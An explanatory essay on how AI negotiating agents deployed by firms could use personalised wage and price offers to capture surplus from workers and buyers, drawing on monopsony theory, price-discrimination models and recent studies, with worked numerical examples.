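# How AI agents that bargain for firms can use personalised offers to take surplus from people

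## What is a personalised offer, and how does it divide the gain from a deal?

A personalised offer is a wage or a price based on an estimate of what a particular person would accept. People who haggle have always made such offers. Firms now hand some of the haggling to AI agents, meaning software that makes, answers and revises offers with little or no human involvement in each deal. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites Walmart, which uses chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, as one example. The counterparty, the person on the other side of the deal, may be a worker, a buyer or a small supplier. If the agent can estimate the worst terms this person would still accept, it can offer those terms or something barely better, and the firm keeps most of the gain from the deal. The economics behind this worry is about a century old.

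### The gain from a deal

A person's bargaining position starts from their outside option, which is what they get if there is no deal. For a worker, that might be another job, unemployment benefit or an evening at home. The outside option largely determines the reservation value, which is the lowest wage a worker would accept (the reservation wage) or the highest price a buyer would pay. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching note from MIT, calls it "the point beyond which a party will not go". The reservation value can change even if the job or product stays the same. *Changing the rules*, a section of CORE Econ's textbook, describes a worker whose prospects elsewhere improve because the government raises unemployment insurance or a good job-search engine becomes available. The employer must then offer more to keep that worker.

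A deal is possible when the two reservation values leave room between them. A firm that values a task at $30 and a worker who would do it for $18 can agree on any wage in between, and Rowe calls that distance the bargaining range. If the worker wanted $32 the range would be negative, and there would be no settlement unless somebody's reservation value changed. The $12 between $18 and $30 is the surplus, the gain from the deal. (Economists also call what a person gets above their outside option a rent, as CORE Econ's *People in conflict over possible benefits* does.)

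The wage determines how the surplus is divided, but not how large it is. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of AI agents that bargain over prices, gives a general formula for the split. If the buyer would pay at most *b*, the seller would take at least *s*, and they agree on a price *p*, then the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The two gains add up to *b* − *s*, whatever *p* is, and a price halfway between *b* and *s* splits the surplus equally. In hiring, the firm is the buyer. At a wage of $24, the firm and the worker in the example gain $6 each; at $19, the firm gains $11 and the worker $1. The worker may well accept $19 because it still leaves them better off than no deal.

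The most direct way to claim the surplus is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which one side names its terms and the other accepts or refuses, with no counteroffers. If a firm knew that a worker's minimum was $18, and the worker cared only about money, it would offer $18.01. Varian (1987), in *Price Discrimination*, a survey of the economic literature, gives two reasons why such offers are not more common. Sellers can seldom commit to walking away, because after a refusal they usually gain more by continuing to bargain. They also seldom know the buyer's reservation value, so a greedier offer brings a greater risk of losing the sale. The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou was less worried about commitment, arguing in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, that a large seller loses so little when one small customer leaves that customers see no point in holding out for a concession. Each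 is probably right about a different kind of market. Varian's argument seems to fit a car dealer with one customer in the showroom, and Pigou's a railway. A platform with a hundred thousand drivers is much more like the railway.

If neither side can commit to a final offer, they bargain in rounds. In the standard model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982 and Fu and colleagues use as their benchmark, the two sides' relative patience determines how they divide the surplus, so someone who needs the money by Friday gets less than someone who can wait.

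### One wage or five

Suppose a job is worth $30 to a firm for each worker it hires, and five workers could do it equally well. Their reservation wages are $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26. Hiring all five would create surpluses of $20, $16, $12, $8 and $4, or $60 in all.

Suppose first that the firm has to pay everyone the same. It can choose how many workers to attract, and these are the results:

| Wage for all | Hires | Firm's gain | Workers' gain |
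|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $20 | $0 |
| $14 | 2 | $32 | $4 |
| $18 | 3 | $36 | $12 |
| $22 | 4 | $32 | $24 |
| $26 | 5 | $20 | $40 |

The firm earns the most, $36, by paying $18 and hiring three workers. The workers gain $8, $4 and nothing, or $12 in total. A fourth worker would bring in $30 and cost $22, a gain of $8, but the firm would also have to pay the other three $4 more each, a loss of $12. So it doesn't hire two people who would have worked for less than the job is worth. The workers' $12 is an information rent, which they keep because the firm does not know which of them would have worked for $10.

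If the firm knows every worker's reservation wage and can make each of them a separate take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers each that wage (or a cent more, to break the tie). It hires all five and earns the whole $60, and the workers gain nothing. Half of the firm's extra $24 previously went to the workers it already employed. The other half comes from hiring the two workers it used to turn away, who are no better or worse off than before. The total gain from trade rises by a quarter, from $48 to $60, while the workers' part of it falls to zero. Much of the disagreement about personalised offers is about which of these two changes matters more.

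The same arithmetic works for a seller. If a product costs $10 to make and five buyers would pay $30, $26, $22, $18 and $14, the best single price is $22. The seller makes three sales and earns $36, and the buyers gain $12. If the seller knows the most each buyer would pay and charges each of them that amount, it again takes $60.

The example assumes that there is no rival employer, that reservation wages never change and that all five workers are equally productive. The last assumption is the easiest to check against data. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026), which reports an experiment, orders workers by reservation wage, as the example does, to form a labour supply curve. It then compares each reservation wage with the value of what workers with that reservation wage produce when paid by the hour. For 55 per cent of workers, the output was worth more than the reservation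 wage. An employer who knew every reservation wage would hire only that 55 per cent, so even perfect knowledge of reservation wages does not always lead to everyone being hired.

A personalised offer does not have to take the customer's whole gain from a deal. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, points out that a firm with imperfect estimates of what customers would pay may charge less than those estimates, to avoid losing customers for whom they are too high. Competitors may also force it to charge less. The note describes an experiment in which ordinary people played competing sellers and knew the most each customer would pay. They charged about 64 per cent of that amount, whether they had one rival or three.

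### Three practices that look alike

Two people can pay different prices, or earn different wages, for reasons unrelated to any estimate of either person, most often because market conditions have changed. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, in its 2025 update on dynamic pricing, uses "dynamic pricing" to mean adjusting prices quickly and often as demand changes, as airlines, hotels and ride-hailing apps do. An OECD paper gives the example of two neighbours on a plane who paid very different fares because one booked early and the other late. Had they booked at the same moment, they would have paid the same. The distinction between dynamic and personalised pricing is somewhat blurred, since people who have to travel at short notice tend to pay more under dynamic pricing, and the CMA notes that it lets firms set prices closer to what consumers are willing to pay. But the price still responds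 to market conditions, and the airline does not need to estimate anything about the individual passenger to set it.

Firms also charge different prices to different groups. Students get cheap rail fares. *The Economics of Welfare* mentions doctors who charged the rich more than the poor, and Cambridge boatmen who asked five shillings from a party of five for an afternoon's hire and one shilling from a single person for the same boat. This is price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for the same thing for reasons other than cost. A personalised offer takes the idea down to the individual: the firm collects data about a person, estimates that person's reservation value and sets the terms accordingly. (Gonzaga's definition of personalised pricing is wider and takes in group prices as well.)

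The three are especially easy to mix up when they involve pay. If a delivery company adds $3 to every job when it rains, it is responding to the market. If it pays new couriers more than existing ones, it is sorting them into groups. If it offers one courier $14 for a trip because that courier took $14 last week, while another gets $18 for the same trip, it is making personalised offers. A courier who compares pay with a colleague sees only that the amounts differ. Dynamic pay, which an algorithm sets anew for each task, can involve any of the three.

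In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the broader term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for systems that pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand, supply or other factors. The term covers both rain bonuses and personalised offers. Dubal sees these systems, including Uber's, as price discrimination carried over from shopping to work, with pay set "perhaps" as low as the system determines that workers will accept. The "perhaps" matters because variable pay alone does not show that a firm has estimated anyone's reservation wage.

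Economists sort price discrimination into three degrees, a classification that goes back to Pigou. In first-degree, or perfect, discrimination the seller charges each person exactly their reservation value. In second-degree discrimination everyone sees the same menu, and what they pay depends on the quantity or version they pick, as with a gym that sells a year's membership for less than twelve single months. In third-degree discrimination the seller charges different prices to groups it can tell apart. The numbering is unhelpful, as the lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording complains. The firm knows everything about the customer in the first degree, nothing in the second and something in the third, so the order ought to be different. (Pigou's own second degree was also something else, a rough approximation to the first with a handful of prices, as a textbook chapter, *Price Discrimination*,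 notes.)

The firm that earns $60 from five workers is practising first-degree discrimination, with wages in place of prices. In practice, personalised offers fall between third-degree and first-degree discrimination, and get closer to first-degree as the estimates improve.

### What an AI agent adds

Pigou thought that only third-degree price discrimination existed in practice. A monopolist could conceivably achieve the first degree by "detailed separate bargaining with every separate customer", but this would involve "enormous cost and trouble" and open the way to mistakes and to bribery of the people doing the bargaining. Nearly seventy years later, Varian found traces of first-degree discrimination in haggling over goods as different as aircraft and refrigerators. He added that anyone who praises the efficiency of haggling should subtract the costs of the haggling itself.

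Older pricing software did part of the work of personalising offers. It could calculate a separate price for each visitor to a website from data such as purchase histories and locations. But it relied on the data it already had, and the encounter itself added little. As Gonzaga observes, a firm sees only whether the customer bought at the price on the screen, not how much the customer was willing to pay.

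An AI agent built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can ask the other side questions as it bargains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, tells the selling agent to work out from the buyer's behaviour whether the buyer's demand is high or low. With each offer, the agent sends the buyer a message, which it may use to "negotiate, probe, or justify", and writes a private note of its current belief about the buyer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, gives a buying agent a similar task. The agent must infer the seller's hidden type, including its reservation price, from how the seller's offers change and the language it uses, and must never reveal its own limit.

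A conversation can reveal a lot about the most a customer would pay, even when nobody mentions a figure. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) describes this maximum as the seller's central unknown. In the paper's experiment, an AI agent shopped for headphones on behalf of an invented consumer whose description gave no budget, and a second model used the dialogue to estimate the most that consumer would pay. Its estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the amounts the researchers had built into the descriptions, which ranged from $50 to $500, and the average error was $48. The result doesn't measure how much real people reveal, because the shoppers were language models, which may play a thrifty student more consistently than a real thrifty student behaves.

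An agent can learn more about a person if it keeps records of earlier conversations. A worker who takes a job for $14 on Monday has shown that their reservation wage that day was no higher than $14. An agent with that record has little reason to offer the same worker $18 on Tuesday, unless the worker's circumstances seem to have changed. It may even make a low offer, called a screening offer, mainly to see whether the worker accepts it.

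No firm would pay a manager to haggle for ten minutes over $2, but an AI agent can do it with thousands of people at once, at very little expense for each. This removes most of Pigou's "cost and trouble" for the firm, though the counterparty still has to spend the ten minutes. A firm can also program its agent never to improve an offer after a refusal. If people believe it will hold to that, the firm gains some of the commitment that Varian's sellers lacked.

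People can have agents too. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies consumer markets in which one AI agent buys and another sells, where the two sides may be more evenly equipped. Here we consider a firm's agent facing a person who bargains alone. That person is also short of information. The worker with a reservation wage of $18, for example, does not usually know that the job is worth $30.

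## What does monopsony theory predict when each worker is offered a different wage?

The firm in the five-worker example pays $18 for work worth $30, and no rival outbids it. In a perfectly competitive labour market, rivals would bid the wage up to $30. An employer has monopsony power if it can pay workers less than their output is worth without losing all of them. Economists developed the theory mainly for employers that pay everyone in a job the same wage. This section starts with that case because it explains what a firm gains by offering different wages.

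### Why people stay when pay is low

Monopsony means a single buyer, but an employer can have power over its workers even with many competitors nearby. Joan Robinson introduced the word to economics in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933), and for decades economists associated it with company towns. Alan Manning's *Monopsony in Motion* (2003) opens with the question of what happens if an employer cuts wages by one cent. Under perfect competition, all its workers would leave at once, but few real employers would expect that.

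*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026), a survey of the field, gives three reasons why workers stay with an employer. There may be few other employers, as for a nurse in a town with one hospital. Workers may hear about only some of the available jobs, and looking for more takes time. Or they may know about all the jobs but not see them as interchangeable, because one is close to home and another has a bearable manager. Caldwell and colleagues think these differences in taste are probably the main source of employers' power. If so, each employer can still have a good deal of power in a market with thousands of employers and easy searching, such as an online platform.

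The usual measure of this power is the labour supply elasticity, the percentage change in the labour a firm attracts when it changes its wage by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, a firm that cuts wages by 10 per cent loses about 20 per cent of its workers. A lower elasticity means the firm has more power. Across the 73 studies that Caldwell and colleagues collected, the median estimate is 1.9, and half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7. Some of that spread comes from differences in the period measured, since workers need time to find other jobs. In one comparison, the elasticity was between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run.

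In *Labor Market Monopsony*, Kline (2025) centres the theory on the employer's ignorance of each worker's outside options. The employer knows only roughly how those options are distributed across the workforce. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm then depends on how widely reservation wages, the lowest wages workers would accept, are spread. If everyone's reservation wage were exactly $18, a firm paying $18 would lose all its workers by paying a cent less. If reservation wages ranged from $5 to $50, a small cut would drive away only the few workers who were close to leaving.

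### The one-wage rule

Suppose each worker's output is worth *p*, the firm pays everyone *w*, and *L* people accept. The firm earns *p* − *w* on each of them. Now suppose it raises the wage by a small amount, *d*. It pays *d* more to each of its *L* workers, which costs *L* × *d*. By the definition of the elasticity, *e*, it also attracts *e* × *L* × *d*/*w* more workers and earns *p* − *w* on each. Raising the wage pays until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

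(*p* − *w*) × *e* × *L* × *d*/*w* = *L* × *d*

Cancelling *L* and *d* and rearranging gives

*w* = *p* × *e*/(1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 2, the firm pays two thirds of what the work is worth, or $20 for a $30 task. With an elasticity of 0.1 it pays one eleventh, or $2.73.

The rule also gives the right answer for the five workers. Each extra $4 on the wage attracts one more worker. Three people work at $18, and a one per cent rise from there is 18 cents. At that rate, the rise attracts 0.045 of a worker, which is 1.5 per cent of three. The elasticity is therefore 1.5, and the rule gives a wage of 1.5/2.5 of $30, or $18.

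As in the five-worker example, the cost of one more worker includes a raise for everyone else. With an elasticity of 2 and a wage of $20, the next hire costs the firm $20 in pay and $10 in raises for existing staff. A worker is worth $30 to the firm, so it stops hiring there, although it would like more applicants at $20 because it makes $10 on each. Kline suggests this as one explanation for the labour "shortages" that employers report in nursing and teaching. Employers could fill the posts by paying more, but that would cost them more than the posts are worth to them.

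### A different wage for each worker

When the firm makes separate offers, it avoids the cost of those raises, so it can keep hiring as long as the next worker's reservation wage is below $30.

If a firm employs 100 people at $20 each and the elasticity is 2 at every wage, the firm earns $1,000 and its workers get $667 more in total than they would have accepted. If it learns everyone's reservation wage and pays exactly that, it employs 225 people and earns $2,250. Of the extra $1,250, $667 comes from the original 100 workers and $583 from the 125 new ones. In relative terms, the hiring gain is much larger than in the five-worker example because many more people have reservation wages just above the single wage.

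The theory therefore predicts more hiring, lower pay for people who were already willing to work, wider pay gaps for the same work, and a transfer of surplus from workers to the firm. The average wage need not fall. The 225 workers earn $20 on average, which is what the 100 earned before. The five workers' personal wages of $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26 average $18, the same as the old single wage. The firm pays its cheaper workers less but adds more expensive ones, and in these two examples the effects cancel, so average pay alone would not reveal the changes.

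*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary theory paper on Uber, makes similar predictions. In its model, the platform infers drivers' reservation wages from the offers they accept and refuse, and sets each driver's pay accordingly. Pay falls most for the drivers who would have accepted least, and pay gaps between drivers widen. Kala also argues that the platform can now afford to hire choosier drivers, who used to stay away, and that passengers may share the gain from this extra hiring through lower fares and shorter waits.

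The prediction about hiring is the easiest to overstate, because a reservation wage measures what a worker would give up by taking a job, not what others would lose. Suppose a worker's reservation wage is $22 because a rival firm pays $22 for work worth $33 to it. A personal offer of $22.01 moves the worker to a job where the output is worth $30. The new employer gains $7.99, but total output falls by $3. Kline makes the general point that low wages do not always mean that the wrong number of people are working, or that they are working in the wrong places. If workers would otherwise be idle, or if the job is a long way from home, a single wage leaves useful work undone, and personal offers can get it done. If reservation wages differ only because some workers have found better-paying employers than others, a single wage may already send people to the most productive firm they can find. Personal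 offers then remove little waste and mostly transfer surplus from workers to the firm.

### Who gets the surplus

The firm takes all of the workers' surplus only if it can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Caldwell and colleagues compare the single wage with individual bargaining in which each worker gets a fixed share of the surplus from their own job. If the five workers each got a quarter, they would earn $15, $18, $21, $24 and $27. Their total gain would be $15, compared with $12 under the single wage, though the worker with the lowest reservation wage would earn $3 less. Individual pay hurts these workers as a group only if the firm's agent can bargain their share below a fifth.

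Even an agent that could make final offers might not want to pay the minimum, because a worker who gains nothing from a job has no reason to fear losing it. In the survey's simple model, effort costs a worker *c*, and the firm catches and dismisses a shirker with probability *P*. The worker makes the effort only if the wage exceeds the outside option by at least *c*/*P*. If effort costs $1 an hour and the firm catches half of all shirkers, it must pay at least $2 an hour above the outside option. One of those dollars compensates the worker for the effort, and the other is a gain. With perfect monitoring, the premium falls to $1 and the worker gains nothing. A platform that tracks every trip is much closer to perfect monitoring than a farmer with a large field.

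Fairness is another reason so many firms have kept a single wage. At one American retailer, workers' decisions to quit depended strongly on what their close colleagues earned but only weakly on what other employers paid. In a study of Indian villages, workers accepted lower wages when asked in private than when asked in public. Caldwell and colleagues report both findings, which suggest that personalised pay is easiest to sustain where workers don't see each other's offers, as when offers arrive on each worker's phone.

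The firm may also have trouble telling whether a worker who holds out for higher pay is more productive. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* found that workers who turned down more generous hourly offers produced more when paid by the piece. A firm that tries to hire everyone at the lowest possible wage may therefore lose its better candidates, and a higher offer to a choosy worker may pay for higher output. But good workers can still get low offers. *Robinson Meets Roy* (Bils, Kaymak and Wu, 2025) predicts that employers hold pay furthest below output for the workers best suited to their particular firm. Brazilian data support this, showing that monopsony power affects high-wage workers within a firm more than low-wage ones. A worker who would produce $40 of output at this firm, but whose best alternative still pays $18, has more surplus to lose than anyone in the five-worker example.

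### When the firm's estimate is wrong

No firm knows reservation wages exactly. Suppose $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26 are now only the firm's estimates, and each worker's true reservation wage is equally likely to be $2 higher or $2 lower. The work is still worth $30.

For the worker whose reservation wage the firm estimates at $14, the firm has two sensible offers. At $16 the worker always accepts, and the firm earns $14. At $12 the worker accepts half the time, and the firm earns $18 if they do, or $9 on average. The firm therefore offers $16. The worker keeps $4 if their reservation wage is $12 and nothing if it is $16, or $2 on average. This gain is an information rent, and only workers whose reservation wage is below the firm's estimate receive it.

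The lower offer becomes more profitable when the estimate is close enough to the value of the work. If the estimate is *m*, the firm earns 28 − *m* for certain with the higher offer and half of 32 − *m* on average with the lower one. These are equal when *m* is $24, so the firm makes the higher offer when the estimate is below $24 and the lower offer when it is above. For example, the firm offers $24 to a worker whose estimate is $26. Half the time the worker refuses, even though they would have done work worth $30 for $28.

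The same calculation for other sizes of error gives these average results:

| Size of error | Workers hired | Firm's gain | Workers' gain | Gain lost through refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | 5 | $55 | $5 | $0 |
| $2 | 4.5 | $51 | $8 | $1 |
| $3 | 4 | $48 | $9 | $3 |

As the estimates improve, refusals disappear and the workers' part of the surplus shrinks, but not at the same rate. Cutting the error from $3 to $2 gives the firm another $3, of which $2 comes from deals that used to fail and $1 from the workers. Cutting it from $1 to zero gives the firm another $5, all from the workers. Once an agent can get nearly every worthwhile deal accepted, improving its estimates further only moves money from the workers to the firm.

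The firm still faces the trade-off behind the single wage, but on a smaller scale, because it now sets one wage for all the workers who look the same to it. Economists apply the same idea to employers that can tell groups of workers apart, and better data make those groups smaller. In Kline's version, the one-wage rule applies within each group, using that group's own labour supply elasticity, so the group that is slower to leave gets a smaller share of what it produces. Robinson reached the same conclusion in 1933.

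These calculations assume a single firm makes personalised offers. Rivals that can do the same may bid for the same worker, and a legal minimum wage would rule out the lowest offers.

### How much power do online employers have?

The lowest elasticities in the literature come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where "requesters" post small tasks, such as labelling a picture, that pay a few cents each. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured the elasticity in two ways.

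The researchers collected records of several hundred thousand batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and checked whether better-paid batches filled faster. A simple comparison would mislead, because unpleasant tasks may pay more and still fill slowly. So they trained a model to predict pay and time to fill from the task's description, the time allowed and other details, then compared the errors in the two predictions. Batches that paid 10 per cent more than predicted filled about 0.8 per cent faster than predicted, which implies an elasticity of 0.08.

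They also reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. In one, 1,800 people who had asked to hear about future work were invited to classify a product review. Three groups of 600 were offered 3, 4 and 5 cents respectively, and nobody could see what the others were offered. In those groups, 357, 351 and 371 people accepted. Raising the pay from 3 cents to 5, an increase of two thirds, brought in 4 per cent more workers. The elasticity across the five experiments averaged 0.14, with more weight given to the more precise ones.

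Under the one-wage rule, an elasticity of 0.14 implies that workers are paid about 12 per cent of what their work is worth. Dube and colleagues estimate less than 20 per cent, using a fuller formula that separates attracting workers from keeping them. They inferred this share without measuring what the tasks were worth to the requesters, and it is right only if requesters use all the power they have. The workers were also making quick decisions about tiny sums, and people may respond much more to pay when they choose where to spend the week. Still, the experiments and the records agree closely, and neither looks like a sign of strong competition.

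At the time, requesters had few ways to pay workers differently beyond limiting a task to people in certain countries or with good approval records. But the experimenters had found an obscure feature that shows a task only to chosen workers, and they used it to offer people different pay for identical work. A requester with estimates of reservation wages could have done the same.

Uber is a harder case because it sets hourly earnings only indirectly, through the fare and its commission. Fisher (2025), in *Monopsony Power in the Gig Economy*, models a driver's hourly earnings as the fare for an hour of driving passengers, times the share of the fare the driver keeps, times the share of working time spent with a passenger. A higher commission brings in more money per trip but drives some drivers away. Passengers then wait longer and some leave, which limits how far the platform can raise its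 commission.

Fisher used Uber's fares and commission around 2017, data on its costs and the results of a pricing experiment to estimate the elasticity at which those fares and that commission would maximise profit. The estimate, 4.27, is quite high for this literature, but it still implies a commission 15 percentage points above the competitive level and drivers' earnings about 15 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. The method assumes that Uber chose its prices to maximise profit, which is a strong assumption about a company that was still spending heavily to grow.

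Other evidence suggests that Uber had less power than this. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2017), two of whom worked at Uber, studied sudden changes in the company's fares in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings moved with the fares at first but returned to their old level within about eight weeks, mainly because drivers spent less of their time with passengers after fares rose and more after they fell. They concluded that the supply of drivers to ride-sharing is highly elastic. If drivers come and go that readily, a platform has little room to hold their pay down. The two papers may differ partly because Fisher infers the elasticity from the company's choices, while Hall and colleagues infer it from the drivers' response.

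### From one wage to many

Fisher's model has one commission rate for all drivers, and the Mechanical Turk estimates come from tasks with one posted price. Neither tells us directly what personal offers would do. They do give some idea of how much there is to take. If the elasticity is the same at every wage, the average worker's gain under a single wage is *w*/(1 + *e*), and a firm that knew every reservation wage could take all of it. For a $30 task, the amounts are:

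| Elasticity | Single wage | Average worker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.73 | $2.48 |
| 1 | $15.00 | $7.50 |
| 2 | $20.00 | $6.67 |
| 4.27 | $24.31 | $4.61 |

Workers have the most to lose from personalised wages when the elasticity of labour supply to the firm is moderate. If it is very low, the employer already takes nearly all the surplus with a single wage, and if it is very high, reservation wages are so close together that knowing each one gains the employer little. Typical estimates, between 1 and 4, fall in the range where a worker's loss would be largest in dollars.

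These amounts are rough because researchers measure the elasticity near the wages firms actually pay, and the formula assumes it stays the same down to a wage of zero. This implies that some people would work for almost nothing, which Kline finds unlikely for most firms. For the five workers, with an elasticity of 1.5 at $18, the formula gives an average gain of $7.20. The true average is $4, because none of them would work for less than $10.

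The elasticity also leaves out how accurately the firm can estimate a particular worker's reservation wage and how the two sides split the surplus above it, the two things that matter most when pay is set individually. Caldwell and colleagues stress that when firms do not post wages, the elasticity no longer measures how far a worker's pay falls short of their output.

Workers' response to a pay cut could even be a misleading measure of a firm's power. If a firm paid all its workers exactly their reservation wages and then cut everyone's pay by one cent, they would all leave. Manning describes the same response under perfect competition, so an economist who measured only the response to the cut would conclude that the firm had no power over its workers.

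## When do personalised prices hurt buyers, and when do they help them?

A seller that knows the most each buyer would pay can take the whole surplus, and so can an employer that knows the lowest wage each worker would accept. Most sellers know less. They may know a buyer's postcode and past orders, and offer the same price to everyone with a similar profile. Whether buyers lose from this depends on which buyers are grouped together and whether another seller is competing for them.

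### Who shares a price with whom

Suppose 18 people want a product that costs nothing to make. Six of them value it at $1, six at $2 and six at $3. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it takes in $18 at $1, $24 at $2 and $18 at $3, so it charges $2. The six people who value the product at $3 gain $1 each, and the six who value it at $1 don't buy. Averaged over all 18 people, the seller earns 4/3 of a dollar per person and the buyers gain 1/3. If everyone had bought, the total surplus would have been $36, or $2 per person.

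Now suppose the seller obtains data that divide the buyers into two groups, and it charges each group whatever earns the most. The result depends on how the data divide them:

| What the seller can tell apart | Prices | Seller's gain | Buyers' gain | People who go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 | $24 | $6 | 6 |
| A group with six $1 buyers, two $2 buyers and three $3 buyers, from the rest | $1 for the group, $2 for the rest | $25 | $11 | 0 |
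| A group with six $1 buyers, two $2 buyers and six $3 buyers, from the rest | $3 for the group, $2 for the rest | $26 | $0 | 8 |
| Every buyer | Each buyer's own value | $36 | $0 | 0 |

In the second row, the group has so few keen buyers that the seller does best by charging $1, and three people who would have paid $3 get the product for $1. Adding three keen buyers to that group is enough to make $3 the best price. The seller earns more than $24 in both cases, so we can't tell from a rise in its profit whether buyers gained or lost.

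Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, identified three limits on how personalised prices can divide the surplus. Buyers never gain less than zero, because they can refuse. A seller with no rivals never earns less than it would with one price, because it can ignore the data. And the two gains can't add up to more than the total surplus. Surprisingly, any division within these limits can be achieved by grouping the buyers in the right way. In the example, if the seller earns $24, the buyers can get anything from nothing to $12 in total, or up to 2/3 of a dollar each on average.

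A single grouping of buyers can produce both extremes, as Bergemann and colleagues showed in a 2013 draft. Suppose one group has six buyers who value the product at $1, two who value it at $2 and four who value it at $3. The seller takes in $12 from them whether it charges $1, $2 or $3. A second group has one $2 buyer and two $3 buyers, and brings in $6 at either $2 or $3. A third group has three $2 buyers, and brings in $6 at $2. The seller earns $24 in total whichever of these prices it picks for each group. If it always picks the lowest, everyone buys and the buyers gain $12 in total, but if it always picks the highest, only nine people buy and none of them gains anything.

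Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found that a secondary claim in the original paper, about using only one group for each price, fails in some cases, but the theorem itself stands. Applying it requires knowing how many buyers there are at each value, and a regulator writing one rule for many markets rarely knows this. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, asks what is possible if the regulator knows only the range of values. When values can lie anywhere up to some maximum, buyers facing a single seller cannot gain more than about 37 per cent of that maximum on average. They can gain that much without any grouping, in a market where the seller has no reason to prefer a high price to a low one.

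These results describe what is possible. A seller with no rivals never loses profit by having more information, so if it chooses its own data, it has no reason to stop at a grouping that helps buyers. It would like to know exactly what each buyer would pay, which would leave buyers with no surplus. Somebody else would have to choose the helpful grouping. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that holds data about buyers and releases it to sellers with the buyers' welfare in mind. Even this company would have to treat people with the same value differently. In the second row of the table, three of the $3 buyers pay $1 and the other three pay $2. People would therefore still have a reason to hide how much they would pay.

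An AI agent that bargains with each buyer separately divides buyers into groups of one, so a keen buyer no longer benefits from sharing a price with people who would pay less.

### A second seller

So far we have assumed that the buyer can buy from only one seller. Thisse and Vives showed in 1988 that competition can reverse the effect of personalised prices. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) starts from their model.

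In a simple model, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street, and buyers are spread evenly along it. The product costs nothing to make, each buyer buys one, and travelling the full length of the street costs a buyer *t*. Position on the street can also represent taste, with buyers near the left end strongly preferring the left-hand seller's product.

If each seller has to charge everyone the same price, both charge *t*. If the left-hand seller cuts its price from *t* by a small amount, *d*, it loses *d*/2 on the half of the street it already serves. It also wins the buyers on the next *d*/(2*t*) of the street, who each pay about *t* and so bring in *d*/2. The gain cancels the loss, so neither seller has a reason to change its price, and each earns *t*/2.

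If both sellers know where each buyer lives, they can quote each one a personal price. A buyer who lives a distance *x* from the left-hand seller, with *x* less than half the street, would spend *tx* travelling to that seller and *t*(1 − *x*) travelling to the other. The right-hand seller will go as low as zero to win this buyer, so the left-hand seller can charge at most the difference in travel costs, *t*(1 − 2*x*).

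If *t* is $8, a buyer next door to a seller pays $8, the same as before. A buyer a quarter of the way to the other seller pays $4, and one halfway between them pays nothing. The average price falls by half, so each seller earns *t*/4 instead of *t*/2, and no buyer pays more than before. Both sellers would prefer that neither had the data. But Rhodes and Zhou point out that if personalising costs nothing, every seller will do it, since a seller with personal prices can still set them all equal if that earns the most.

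Competition also changes what a seller needs to know. The left-hand seller's price depends on how much the buyer prefers its product to the other one, not on how much the buyer would pay if there were no alternative. A rich buyer who would be happy with either product may pay less than a poorer one attached to one brand.

### When competition fails to protect buyers

The even spread of buyers along the street matters. If more of them live near the middle, sellers with a single price compete harder for them and charge less than *t*. Personal prices stay the same, so buyers near the ends pay more under personal prices than under a single price. Rhodes and Zhou prove that buyers as a whole still gain from personal prices if everyone would buy at the single price and enough buyers have weak preferences rather than strong ones.

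The condition that everyone would buy is demanding, and Rhodes and Zhou think it is less realistic than the alternative. Suppose the product costs $10 to make, and a buyer values one seller's version at $30 and the other's at $25. The second seller can go down to $10, which would leave the buyer a gain of $15, so the first seller can charge at most $15. If the second version is worth only $8 to this buyer, its seller would have to sell below cost to attract them, so the first can charge $30. A market can have several competing sellers and still contain many buyers for whom only one is a real option.

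Higher production costs favour personal pricing by making such buyers more common. They also favour it because, when two sellers compete for the same buyer, a $1 rise in costs raises the personal price by $1, while sellers with a single price usually absorb part of the rise.

Rhodes and Zhou calculated when personal prices would do buyers more harm than good in markets with two sellers. The answer depended on how they assumed buyers' values were distributed. In three of their examples, buyers lost overall once the share of people who would go without at the single price reached 18, 24 and 29 per cent. More sellers help, but the number needed also depends on the distribution. In simulations with a fixed production cost, buyers gained from personal prices with three sellers under one distribution, but needed seven under another and never gained under a third.

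The effect on buyers also changes if only some sellers have the data. Rhodes and Zhou give the example of Amazon, which knows much more about shoppers than the small retailers that sell similar products on its site. In their model, the sellers without data post their prices first, and the informed sellers then respond with personal ones. When production costs are low and nearly everyone buys anyway, this is the worst arrangement for buyers. An informed seller uses targeted discounts to win people whom a rival's product would have suited better, and the sellers' combined profit goes up. Buyers might then gain if the informed seller had to share its data or stop personalising its prices.

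In the long run, new sellers may enter the market. A new seller that can set personalised prices earns exactly what its product adds to the total surplus, so the market attracts about the right number of sellers, and buyers tend to benefit. But if the market has room for only one seller, buyers may be better off with a single price.

### Employers that compete for workers

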